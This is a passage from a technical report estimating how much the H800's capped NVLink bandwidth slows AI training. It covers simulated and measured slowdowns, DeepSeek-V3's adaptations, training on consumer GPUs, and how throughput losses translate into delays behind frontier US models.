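| 4 | 8 | 122.8 | 137.7 | 12% |
| 2 | 16 | 127.9 | 133.4 | 4% |

The fastest H100 run splits each layer over four chips, and the fastest H800 run splits it over two. The H800 run is 9% slower. Replaying the fastest H100 run with slower links would give a slowdown of 12%, and replaying a run with eight chips per layer would give 25%. Using the two-chip split on both the H100 and the H800 would give only 4%, because that split is slower than the four-chip split on the H100.

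The choice of split can matter much more than the cap. Tithi and colleagues ranked the 5,000 best configurations for the same number of chips. Performance varied by up to 80% on clusters with separate scale-up and scale-out networks, but by only 5% on a simulated cluster with equally fast links everywhere. Engineers with slow links therefore have more to gain from a thorough search.

A formula-based search is likely to understate the penalty for most teams, because it assumes that engineers can use whichever split the formulas predict is fastest. Their software may not support that split, or may run it less efficiently than predicted.

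## Measuring what remains after engineers adapt

A simulator can find the best way to split a model at each link speed, but only a test on real chips can show how much of the predicted gain engineers achieve. One such test is an adaptation ladder. The tester starts with software designed for uncapped chips, makes one change at a time, and times a few training steps after each change on both capped and uncapped chips. The difference in step time between the two after the last change is the penalty that remains after adaptation.

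### Building the ladder

The table shows times for the dense model from the simulation example, which has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 32 chips per copy. Times are again scaled so that the arithmetic alone takes 100. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | H100 | H800 | Slowdown if both chips get the change | Apparent slowdown if only the H800 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
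| None (eight chips per layer, no overlap) | 130.9 | 163.6 | 25% | 25% |
| Overlap half of each transfer with arithmetic | 117.8 | 134.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Choose the fastest split for each chip | 116.9 | 124.3 | 6% | −5% |
| Send 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones | 111.2 | 117.6 | 6% | −10% |

When the tester adapts the software for both chips, the H800 is 6% slower than the H100. If the tester adapts it only for the H800, that chip's final time is 10% below the H100's original time, so the capped chip appears faster. The comparison is misleading because overlapping transfers and sending fewer bytes help any chip that spends time waiting for data, including the H100. Tuning only the capped chip therefore makes the penalty look too small, and enough tuning can make it look negative.

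The measured benefit of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. In this example, sending 8-bit numbers reduces the slowdown by less than one percentage point because it is the last change. If it had come first, it would have cut the slowdown from 25% to 14%, as overlap did. To find out what each change contributes, a tester should also remove one change at a time from the finished software and measure how much speed is lost.

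Both chips should get the same list of possible changes and the same number of recorded trials, and the tester should drop any change that slows a particular chip. CCL-Bench's tuning agent offers a simple way to keep the tuning effort comparable. Ding and colleagues let it try 15 configurations per training program, varying five settings, and recorded every attempt, including failures.

The tester should judge each change by step time, because other measures can mislead. When Ding and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on A100s, the runs that overlapped more communication with arithmetic took longer. Those runs spread the experts over groups of four chips instead of eight, and the extra traffic this created outweighed the benefit of the better overlap.

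Some changes, such as using 8-bit numbers, can affect how well the model learns. For these, the tester also has to compare the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error on text.

### How DeepSeek adapted to the H800

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of engineers adapting to a bandwidth cap. Zhao and colleagues present its design as a response to the H800's limits, including its slower NVLink. However, several changes address the network between servers, which Nvidia did not slow.

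The most direct response to the cap was to train without tensor parallelism. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, engineers divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers.

Avoiding tensor parallelism made memory scarcer, because each chip had to hold whole layers except for the experts. To make room, DeepSeek's engineers reran some low-compute operations during the backward pass, kept many intermediate results as 8-bit numbers and stored the optimizer's running averages as 16-bit numbers. They also moved a spare averaged copy of the parameters to the host computers' memory. They describe the extra work as minor but give no timings for it.

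#### Sending less data between experts

Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them. (A shared expert also processes every token.) The simplest method would send eight copies of each token over the network and bring eight results back. With 16-bit numbers, that takes 32 bytes for each of the 7,168 numbers that represent a token. DeepSeek reduced this in three steps:

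| Method | Copies per token | Bytes per number, out and back | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per expert | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| One copy per server | 5.3 | 4 | 21 |
| At most four servers per token | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8-bit numbers on the way out | 4 | 3 | 12 |

When a server gets only one copy of a token, the chip that receives it forwards it over NVLink to the other chips in that server that hold chosen experts. If the model chose experts at random, each token would need an average of 5.3 copies, so limiting it to four servers cuts average traffic by about a quarter and worst-case traffic by half. Sending tokens out as 8-bit numbers saves another quarter. The results come back as 16-bit numbers because they are more sensitive to rounding.

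For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, these steps cut the transfer time for one layer's forward pass from about 19 milliseconds to 7 at full network speed. These figures are calculated from the published design and slightly overstate the traffic because some tokens use experts in their own server.

Engineers with H100s would have the same reasons to take these steps, since H100 servers typically have the same 400-gigabit network adapters. A faster NVLink would hardly speed up this exchange, because the H800's NVLink can already forward tokens as fast as they arrive. With eight experts on four servers, each token that arrives over the network goes to two experts on average. Tokens arrive at up to 50 GB/s, so forwarding them takes up to 100 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, less than the roughly 160 GB/s the H800 can achieve.

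The cap does restrict which models a lab can choose. The technical report calculates that a token could use up to 13 experts on four servers before forwarding over NVLink became slower than the network. If an H100 achieves about 360 GB/s, the same calculation gives about 29 experts. DeepSeek used only eight, but a lab with H100s would have had more designs to choose from.

#### Overlapping the exchange with arithmetic

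Even a reduced exchange can take a long time. The technical report puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so a chip that alternated between the two would spend about half its time waiting. To address this, DeepSeek used a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. It splits each pass into computing attention, sending tokens to experts, running the experts and returning the results. The chip computes for one batch while the other uses the network.

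The published timings allow a rough estimate of the gain from overlapping the data exchange with arithmetic. The overlapped phase took 14.0 seconds of a 19.9-second step. If the exchange and the arithmetic each took about that long, doing them one after the other would have made the whole step about 70% longer, or about 60% longer if the chip could have used all its computing units for arithmetic whenever it wasn't sending data.

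DualPipe also reduces the idle time while the pipeline fills and drains. In an example with 16 stages, a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and spends half its time on the gradients of the parameters. The technical report's formulas then give idle time equal to 45 forward passes for the ordinary schedule, 15 for the best earlier schedule and 14 for DualPipe. DualPipe's main advantage over that earlier schedule was therefore the overlap of communication with computation.

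DualPipe keeps two copies of the parameters on the chips because it feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work found this two-way design unnecessary and removed it. A penalty measured in 2024 with the original version could therefore be out of date for both capped and uncapped chips.

### What the adaptation still costs

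The clearest remaining loss is in computing capacity, because DeepSeek assigned 20 of each H800's 132 computing units to communication. These units forwarded data between the network and NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted numbers between formats, while their matrix-multiplication hardware sat idle.

Returning these units to arithmetic could save at most about 2.1 seconds per step. This assumes the paired phase would speed up in proportion to the number of units, shrinking from 14.0 to 11.8 seconds. Reserving the units therefore makes each step up to 12% longer. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because memory bandwidth and power also limit the chip's speed. Very little of it is due to the cap, since an H100 using the same software would also need units to move tokens between servers.

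Avoiding tensor parallelism is different, because an H100 would greatly reduce the overhead of tensor parallelism. The earlier rough estimate that the cap slowed training by about 12% is based on the idle time in DeepSeek's 16-stage pipeline.

Restricting the model's design could also lower its quality. If the model chose experts at random, fewer than one token in five would meet the four-server limit. Training can teach the model to work within the limit, but most tokens probably lose some of the experts they would otherwise use. Tokens per second would not reflect any resulting loss of quality. The bandwidth cap would not be responsible for all of that loss, because the four-server limit saves network traffic on an H100 cluster too.

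Engineering labour is harder to price. Pretraining took about 54 days and cost $5.3 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. If the cap slowed the run by 10%, it added five days and about $480,000. A team that spent several months writing special software could easily cost more than that and delay its first run by more than five days. But later runs can reuse the software, and a lab with H100s would have had to do some of the same work.

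Some of this effort also produces methods that are never used. Zhao and colleagues developed an 8-bit logarithmic format for the data that experts send back, and it preserved accuracy better than the standard 8-bit formats in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters. But DeepSeek didn't use it because converting the numbers would have added 50% to 100% overhead to the exchange. DeepSeek's published training cost excludes all such research and earlier tests.

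### Which of DeepSeek's steps have published tests

An ablation is a test that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. DeepSeek has published ablations for only a few of its changes, and these mostly measure model quality.

| Change | Published evidence | Would it also help H100s? |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | No comparison | Perhaps |
| At most four servers per token | Accuracy tests mentioned, but no figures | Yes |
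| Overlap through DualPipe | Idle-time formulas and timings of the finished system | Yes |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Loss compared with 16-bit training on two smaller models | Yes |

In the 8-bit tests, DeepSeek trained models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training, a difference DeepSeek considers within normal random variation. These tests show that 8-bit training did little harm to quality, but they don't show how much time it saved on the H800.

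Zhao and colleagues explain that a full set of ablations on the final model would have been too expensive. They tested each technique on small models, made brief adjustments at large scale and then combined everything in one training run.

That reasoning applies to tests of quality, which need long runs, but tests of speed are much cheaper. Sixty steps of DeepSeek-V3 take 20 minutes on 2,048 chips, or about 680 chip-hours, which would cost around $1,400 at DeepSeek's assumed price. The larger expense would be maintaining, for each change, a working version of the software without it, and making the full model fit in memory with tensor parallelism or an ordinary pipeline.

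DeepSeek would also have needed H100s to measure how much each of its changes helped on that chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports one later H100 measurement by Nvidia, made with some of the same software. But Nvidia tested only a finished system, so the result can't show how much each change contributed.

### When software matters more than the cap

The H800 slowdowns in the ladder above range from 6% to 25%. Differences between training programs, or between versions of the same program, can easily be larger.

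In CCL-Bench's test on 16 A100s, Megatron-LM was fastest with each layer split over four chips (tensor parallelism), taking 0.44 seconds per step. TorchTitan was fastest without tensor parallelism, taking 1.50 seconds per step. Over the 15 attempts, tuning cut the step time by a factor of up to 19 for Megatron-LM and up to eight for TorchTitan.

This was a small training job in which the chips did little arithmetic between exchanges of data, so the differences would probably be smaller in a large pretraining run. But the choice of program could also change the measured effect of a cap. TorchTitan's best settings sent no tensor-parallel traffic over NVLink, so a slower NVLink would probably have hurt its performance less than Megatron-LM's. A tester who used only TorchTitan might find a low penalty because the program was already slow for other reasons.

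Large differences also appear between versions of well-tuned software. In the GPT-3 test on H100s, the year of software updates raised utilization from 34% to 54% and made training 57% faster, nearly twice the top of the range that Reuters reported for the H800. Patel and Nishball attribute the gain partly to faster matrix multiplications and partly to communication software that occupies fewer of the chip's computing units. The second improvement reduces the same kind of overhead that DeepSeek incurred by using 20 units for communication.

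These gains shrink as software matures. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Nishball saw only a slight improvement between November 2024 and April 2025. A ladder built soon after a chip's launch may therefore mostly measure how mature the chip's software is. The tester can reduce this problem by using the same software version on both chips and repeating the comparison after major updates.

The GPT-3 test also shows why the uncapped chips need their own search. Each H100 server connects eight chips, but Nvidia's engineers split each layer over only four because an eight-way split would have left each chip with matrices too small to multiply efficiently. Assuming an eight-way split for the H100 would make the baseline too slow, so the comparison would understate the H800's penalty.

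### Cards without a fast direct link

Desktop graphics cards are a more extreme test of adaptation. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory and no NVLink, so data moves between cards over PCIe at 64 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 600 GB/s for an A100. Its advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic is 330 trillion operations per second, slightly higher than the A100's 312 trillion.

In *MEPipe*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on 64 of these cards. Their software cuts each sequence into slices and passes them through a pipeline one after another. This reduces the memory needed for intermediate results without adding traffic between cards. On a 13-billion-parameter model, each card delivered 116 trillion operations per second, an MFU of 35%. The 64 cards took about as long per step as 32 A100s.

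Sun and colleagues used 32-bit numbers to add up the products in each matrix multiplication, so that training on the RTX 4090 would converge as it did on the A100s. The RTX 4090 does this at only half its advertised peak, or about 165 trillion operations per second, so the table uses that lower peak. Against the advertised peak, the RTX 4090 would look about half as efficient as the A100, which reached 71% of its peak in the same comparison, and the difference could be mistaken for the effect of slow links.

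| Model | Step time, 64 RTX 4090s | Step time, 32 A100s | RTX 4090's share of the lower peak | A100's share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3.2 s | 3.2 s | 68% | 71% |
| Llama 13B | 5.9 s | 6.1 s | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 34B | 17.0 s | 16.2 s | 62% | 69% |

On this basis, the RTX 4090 was 1% to 10% less efficient than the A100, although its connection to other cards was about nine times slower. That range includes the effects of both its small memory and its slow link. The estimate is imprecise because the two chips may reach different shares of their peaks even on a single matrix multiplication. But it suggests that most of the difference between 35% and 71% came from the arithmetic.

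The tests also include several adaptations engineers could make. Delaying part of the gradient calculation to fill idle time made training 9.4% faster. Splitting each sequence across two cards instead of keeping it on one reduced the pipeline's idle time from 64% to 47% and shortened a step from 3.62 to 3.20 seconds. Using four cards reduced idle time further, to 30%, but the extra communication and smaller matrix multiplications lengthened the step to 3.77 seconds.

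MEPipe's speedup over existing software also depended on batch size. It trained the 13-billion-parameter model 36% faster than the best alternative with 128 sequences per step, and 68% faster with 32. The measured benefit of an adaptation can therefore vary even on the same cards.

#### Tuning both kinds of chip

*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a server of eight RTX 4090s with one of eight A800s, with both running the new RoundPipe software. RoundPipe keeps the model in the host computer's memory and sends groups of layers to whichever card is next in line, so no card has to hold a fixed part of the model.

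With RoundPipe, the RTX 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed of A800s running the best existing software, so they needed at most 32% more time. But RoundPipe also ran on the A800s, at 0.98 to 1.47 times the speed of the best existing software. If the 76% and the 1.47 came from the same model, the RTX 4090s would have taken 93% longer than A800s also running RoundPipe. Relying on the 32% figure alone would repeat the error from the example ladder, this time in a test on real hardware.

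RoundPipe doesn't use NVLink, even on the A800. It passes all its data through the host computer, so a cap on NVLink would not slow it. On smaller models, it ran at nearly the same speed as the best existing software, which did use NVLink. But the study covers fine-tuning on a single server with 800 GB of host memory, which is far easier to arrange than pretraining on thousands of cards.

Chinese companies may now be trying desktop chips on a larger scale. *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* (Liu, The Information, December 2026) reported that ByteDance and others had found they could train models by connecting large numbers of them. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the report, identifies the chip as Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, which went on sale in September and complies with US export rules. It describes early tests of pretraining small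 models, and reports that the chips use more power and cost more to run than data centre chips. It puts Chinese orders at more than 10 million chips, while Nvidia plans to make 6 million over the next one to two years.

The public accounts don't include tokens per second, utilization or cluster size, so readers can't use them to estimate the slowdown. Large orders suggest that buyers expect the chips to be useful, but companies may accept a very inefficient chip if they can't buy a better one.

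### Methods that change how the model learns

The adaptations so far are mostly meant to make the same training run faster. Engineers can also change the training method so that the chips communicate less often. The model may then have a higher loss after the same number of tokens, while MFU stays the same or rises.

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is the best-known example. It works as follows:

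1. Each group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different text for many steps, often hundreds, without contacting the other groups.
2. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange.
3. The groups average these movements and use the result to update a shared model. This update includes momentum, meaning that it also carries forward part of the previous updates.
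4. Every group copies the shared model and continues from there.

Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients at every step, so exchanging once every 500 steps cuts average traffic by a factor of about 500. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 H100s, one exchange took 0.69 seconds and the arithmetic for each step took 8.3 seconds. On a network 100 times slower, an exchange would take 69 seconds. If communication and arithmetic didn't overlap, exchanging at every step would make training take about nine times as long, but exchanging every 500 steps would add less than 2%.

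The copies drift apart between exchanges because each group learns from only part of the text, and averaging the copies can undo some of what they learned. More groups or longer gaps generally make this worse, although careful tuning can reduce the effect. Most of the evidence that such rare exchanges work comes from small models.

DiLoCo would do little to overcome the H800's cap. It reduces traffic between copies of the model, which mostly crosses the network between servers. Tensor-parallel traffic inside each copy would still pass over the slow NVLink at every layer. DiLoCo is more useful when the network between servers or data centres is slow, as it would be between Scher and Thiergart's capped pods.

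#### A combined penalty

To include the cost in learning, the tester needs to know how many more tokens the adapted method requires to reach the same loss:

total penalty = (1 + slowdown per token) × (1 + share of extra tokens) − 1

For example, suppose a slow network makes ordinary training take 40% longer per token, while a method that rarely exchanges data takes only 3% longer per token but needs 10% more tokens. The second method's total penalty is 1.03 × 1.10 − 1, or 13%. That is much less than 40%, but more than the 3% we would get by measuring only tokens per second.

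A tester can estimate the extra tokens from a few smaller runs. If the adapted method reaches a certain loss after 110 billion tokens and the ordinary method reaches it after 100 billion, the adapted method needs 10% more tokens. Each token count tested needs its own complete run, because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Reading the loss halfway through a longer run would make the ordinary method look worse than it is. The tester should also repeat the comparison at several model sizes, since the percentage may change.

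A small difference in loss can correspond to a much larger difference in the number of training tokens needed. Published scaling laws suggest that, for a run of about a trillion tokens, 10% more tokens lower the loss by roughly 0.2%. Offsetting a 0.25% increase in loss, the upper limit in DeepSeek's 8-bit tests, would therefore take about 13% more tokens. 8-bit training may well not raise the loss at all, because the measured differences were within random variation. But a test that can't detect a 0.25% change in loss also can't rule out a penalty as large as many estimates of the slowdown from the H800's bandwidth cap.

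RoundPipe gives recent figures for a milder change in method. Its standard version calculates each new gradient while the host processor is still applying the previous one, so the chips work with parameters that are one update old. On the RTX 4090s, this version was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing software for models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. A version that waited for each update was 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast as that software. If the ends of the two ranges come from the same models, not waiting made training about 30% faster.

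The combined formula implies that a method that processes tokens 30% faster reaches the target loss sooner as long as it needs less than 30% more tokens. Luo and colleagues measure speed and maximum sequence length, and cite earlier studies for the claim that a delay of one update does not harm learning. If that holds for their models, they keep the full 30% gain. If the delay required 10% more tokens, the gain would shrink to 18%.

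## From lost throughput to lost capability

A bandwidth cap reduces how much computing a developer gets from each chip, but the effect on the developer's models depends on how it responds. It can use more chips, train for longer, or settle for a smaller run, and only the last of these directly produces a weaker model.

### From training speed to effective compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a run:

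training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × MFU × seconds

Of these four factors, a cap lowers only MFU. Developers also keep improving their training methods, so the same amount of arithmetic produces a better model each year. Effective compute takes this into account:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the method

The efficiency is relative to a reference method. If a new method reaches the same quality with a third of the arithmetic, its efficiency is 3.

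The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many. Yet the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 137 on the institute's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, while GPT-4 scored 126. Efficiency therefore rose at least sixfold in two years, or about 2.5-fold a year, although some of that gain may come from training on other models' outputs.

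Suppose a cap removes 20% of throughput, which is a slowdown of 25%. This is slightly above the highest H800 penalty that the matched DeepSeek-V3 runs allow under a generous assumption about tuning. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, the developer has these options:

| Response | Change | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 25% more | 2,048 chips | 2,560 chips |
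| Longer run | 25% more time | 54 days | 68 days |
| Smaller run | 20% less compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations |

Adding chips or extending the run would take 25% more chip-hours, which would cost about $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. In practice, a developer adding chips would need slightly more than 25% extra, because MFU usually falls as a cluster grows.

### What a smaller run does to quality

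Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the formula gives the lowest loss with about 71 billion parameters and 7.8 trillion tokens. With 20% less compute, the best choice is a 64-billion-parameter model trained on 6.9 trillion tokens.

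The predicted loss rises by 0.3%, from 1.874 to 1.881. That is only slightly more than the 0.25% difference that DeepSeek treated as normal random variation in its 8-bit tests. The formula comes from experiments on much smaller, dense models, so the exact figure is unreliable for a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3. But any scaling law with similar exponents would also give a small increase.

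The loss in effective compute may be slightly larger than 20%, because many improvements in training methods help larger runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grew smoothly between those points, cutting a run's compute by 20% would also make the method about 2.5% less efficient, so effective compute would fall by 22%.

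### Converting the loss into delay

A change in loss of 0.3% is hard to interpret, so forecasters often convert lost compute into time. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a slowdown sets the developer back by:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 + slowdown) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 25% slowdown equals 1.8 months of growth. If a developer could make up the loss only by improving its methods, and efficiency tripled each year, the delay would be 2.4 months. Both growth rates are common assumptions, and other estimates give somewhat different delays.

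Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the training compute of notable models doubled about every five months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). That is 5.3-fold growth a year. The supply of chips has grown more slowly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

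| What grows | Yearly growth | Delay from a 5% slowdown | Delay from a 10% slowdown | Delay from a 25% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and methods together | 13.5-fold (assumed) | 0.2 months | 0.4 months | 1.0 month |
| Training compute, Stanford's estimate | 5.3-fold | 0.4 months | 0.7 months | 1.6 months |
| Training compute | 4.5-fold (assumed) | 0.4 months | 0.8 months | 1.8 months |
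| Total computing capacity | 3.3-fold | 0.5 months | 1.0 month | 2.2 months |
| Efficiency of methods | 3-fold (assumed) | 0.5 months | 1.0 month | 2.4 months |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5-fold | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.9 months |

Adding the 1.8 months and the 2.4 months would be wrong because each is the time needed to make up the same loss through improvements in compute or methods alone. A developer whose compute and methods both improve needs only about one month. The size of the slowdown affects the delay more than the choice of growth rate does. Going from a 5% to a 25% slowdown multiplies the delay by 4.6, while the separate growth rates for compute and methods differ by a factor of less than two.

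The delay for a single run can be shorter than the one in the table. A developer that extends a 54-day run by 25% finishes two weeks late. If the next run starts late and is also slower, the delays accumulate. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the total delay levels off at about 1.8 months, because by then the larger cluster makes up for the lost speed.

Delay can also be converted into benchmark points. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best score therefore rose by about 1.6 points a month, so a one-month delay would lower a model's score by about that much. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model can be four points wide, so nobody could detect the effect of a 25% slowdown by comparing two models' scores.

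### Why scarcity makes the delay longer

These delays assume that a capped developer's compute keeps growing as fast as everyone else's, but it grows more slowly if the developer can't buy enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 had taken 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations by December 2025, only 24% more than DeepSeek-V3 a year earlier. At that rate, making up for a 25% slowdown with compute alone would take about a year. With methods also improving threefold a year, it would take two months. DeepSeek built the later model by training the earlier one further, so its total computing power grew by more than 24%.

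Scarcity also forces developers to choose between training models and running them for customers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, suspended new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributes the suspension to surging demand and a shortage of computing power. *KIMI之殇* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes research at Moonshot as competing for chips with running models for customers. It reports that China's daily token use almost quadrupled in the six months to June 2026, to about 500 trillion.

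A cap that slows both training and serving customers can cut training compute by a much larger percentage than it cuts each chip's throughput. Suppose a developer uses half of its 100 chips to serve customers, and a cap then cuts every chip's throughput by 20%. The developer now needs 62.5 chips to serve the same customers, which leaves 37.5 for training. Those chips do as much work as 30 uncapped ones, down from 50, so training compute falls by 40%. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a 40% loss causes a delay of 4.1 months, compared with 1.8 months for a 20% loss.

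This example fits a cap on memory bandwidth better than it fits the H800's cap on scale-up bandwidth, because memory bandwidth limits text generation. A slower scale-up link matters for serving mainly when the developer has to split a model across several chips.

Slower experiments can also lengthen the delay. Researchers test new methods on many small and medium-sized runs, and a cap can reduce the number they complete. If this made their methods improve 10% more slowly, those methods would fall a further 1.2 months behind every year. After two years, the developer would have lost about 20% of its effective compute, in addition to the direct loss. Little evidence exists on how strongly progress depends on the number of experiments. A developer can also adopt methods that others have tested and published, and small experiments may fit on one server, where they need no network, or on one chip,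 where they don't use the capped link.

### The gap between US and Chinese models

If the cap mattered a lot, models from capped developers should trail the best US models by more than the few weeks calculated above. Several organisations measure that gap, mostly by checking how much earlier a US model reached the same score.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

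More recent estimates are lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones, using an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release. By 3 December, no better open model was available, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Kimi is Chinese and Claude is American, so this also compares China with the United States, though a closed Chinese model could be ahead of Kimi.

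The table converts each gap into a shortfall in effective compute, assuming that compute and methods together grow 13.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap | Equivalent shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | 8 months | 5.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and US models | 7 months on average | 4.6-fold |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average | 2.4-fold |
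| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 93 days | 1.9-fold |
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 64 days | 1.6-fold |

A 10% slowdown corresponds to a 1.1-fold shortfall, and a 25% slowdown to a 1.25-fold shortfall. An H800-sized penalty alone would therefore produce a gap of two weeks to a month. Even the smallest gap in the table is about two months, and the average is seven months.

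A slower growth rate makes the cap look more important. If developers could catch up only by increasing training compute 4.5-fold a year, a 64-day gap would equal a 1.3-fold shortfall in compute, and a 25% slowdown would account for most of it. The same slowdown would still account for only a quarter of a seven-month gap.

The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, but only four to six months behind on public ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK and US governments' testing bodies, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. In the same month, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the model's high ranking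 for text responses as evidence that the US lead might have collapsed.

Other measures suggest a small or moderate gap. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best US and Chinese models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, where length is the time the task takes a person.

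### Other explanations for the gap

The gap can't be used to estimate the penalty because the developers differ in almost everything, not just their chips' bandwidth. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best proprietary model at release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Export controls restricted neither US company, yet their lags differ by more than three months, longer than any delay in the table of growth rates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo despite the controls.

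The most obvious difference is the number of chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If the largest training runs differed by the same factor, Chinese models would be about nine months behind when counting progress in both compute and methods, or 16 months behind when counting growth in compute alone. Both figures exceed most of the measured gaps, so the number of chips could explain the whole gap even if every chip had full bandwidth. The comparison is rough because US data centres also serve foreign customers and several US companies share the chips.

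Training compute predicts capability only loosely. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the ECI. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 still used about 12 times as much compute. Variation this large would hide the effect of a 20% loss of compute.

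Some Chinese developers may not have trained on capped chips at all. Nvidia could no longer sell them the H800 freely after October 2023. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) says that Moonshot wanted more access to Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a model significantly larger than K3. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 75,000 chips, or about 37 clusters the size of DeepSeek's. Since January 2026, case-by-case licensing has also offered a legal route to the H200, under conditions that Baker McKenzie (2026) describes as strict.

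DeepSeek-R1 is a cleaner case because DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, which the company had trained on H800s. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest around then. This is hard to reconcile with a cap that severely impaired training, but compatible with one that delayed DeepSeek by a few weeks.

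Training data and distillation, which means learning from other models' outputs, could hide part of a compute shortage. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of the compute used to train that model. US companies have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale and have added defences against it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that K3.1 Pro's gains despite those defences suggest distillation is not the main cause of Chinese progress. It also reports Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from a new architecture. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on distillation, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences improved.

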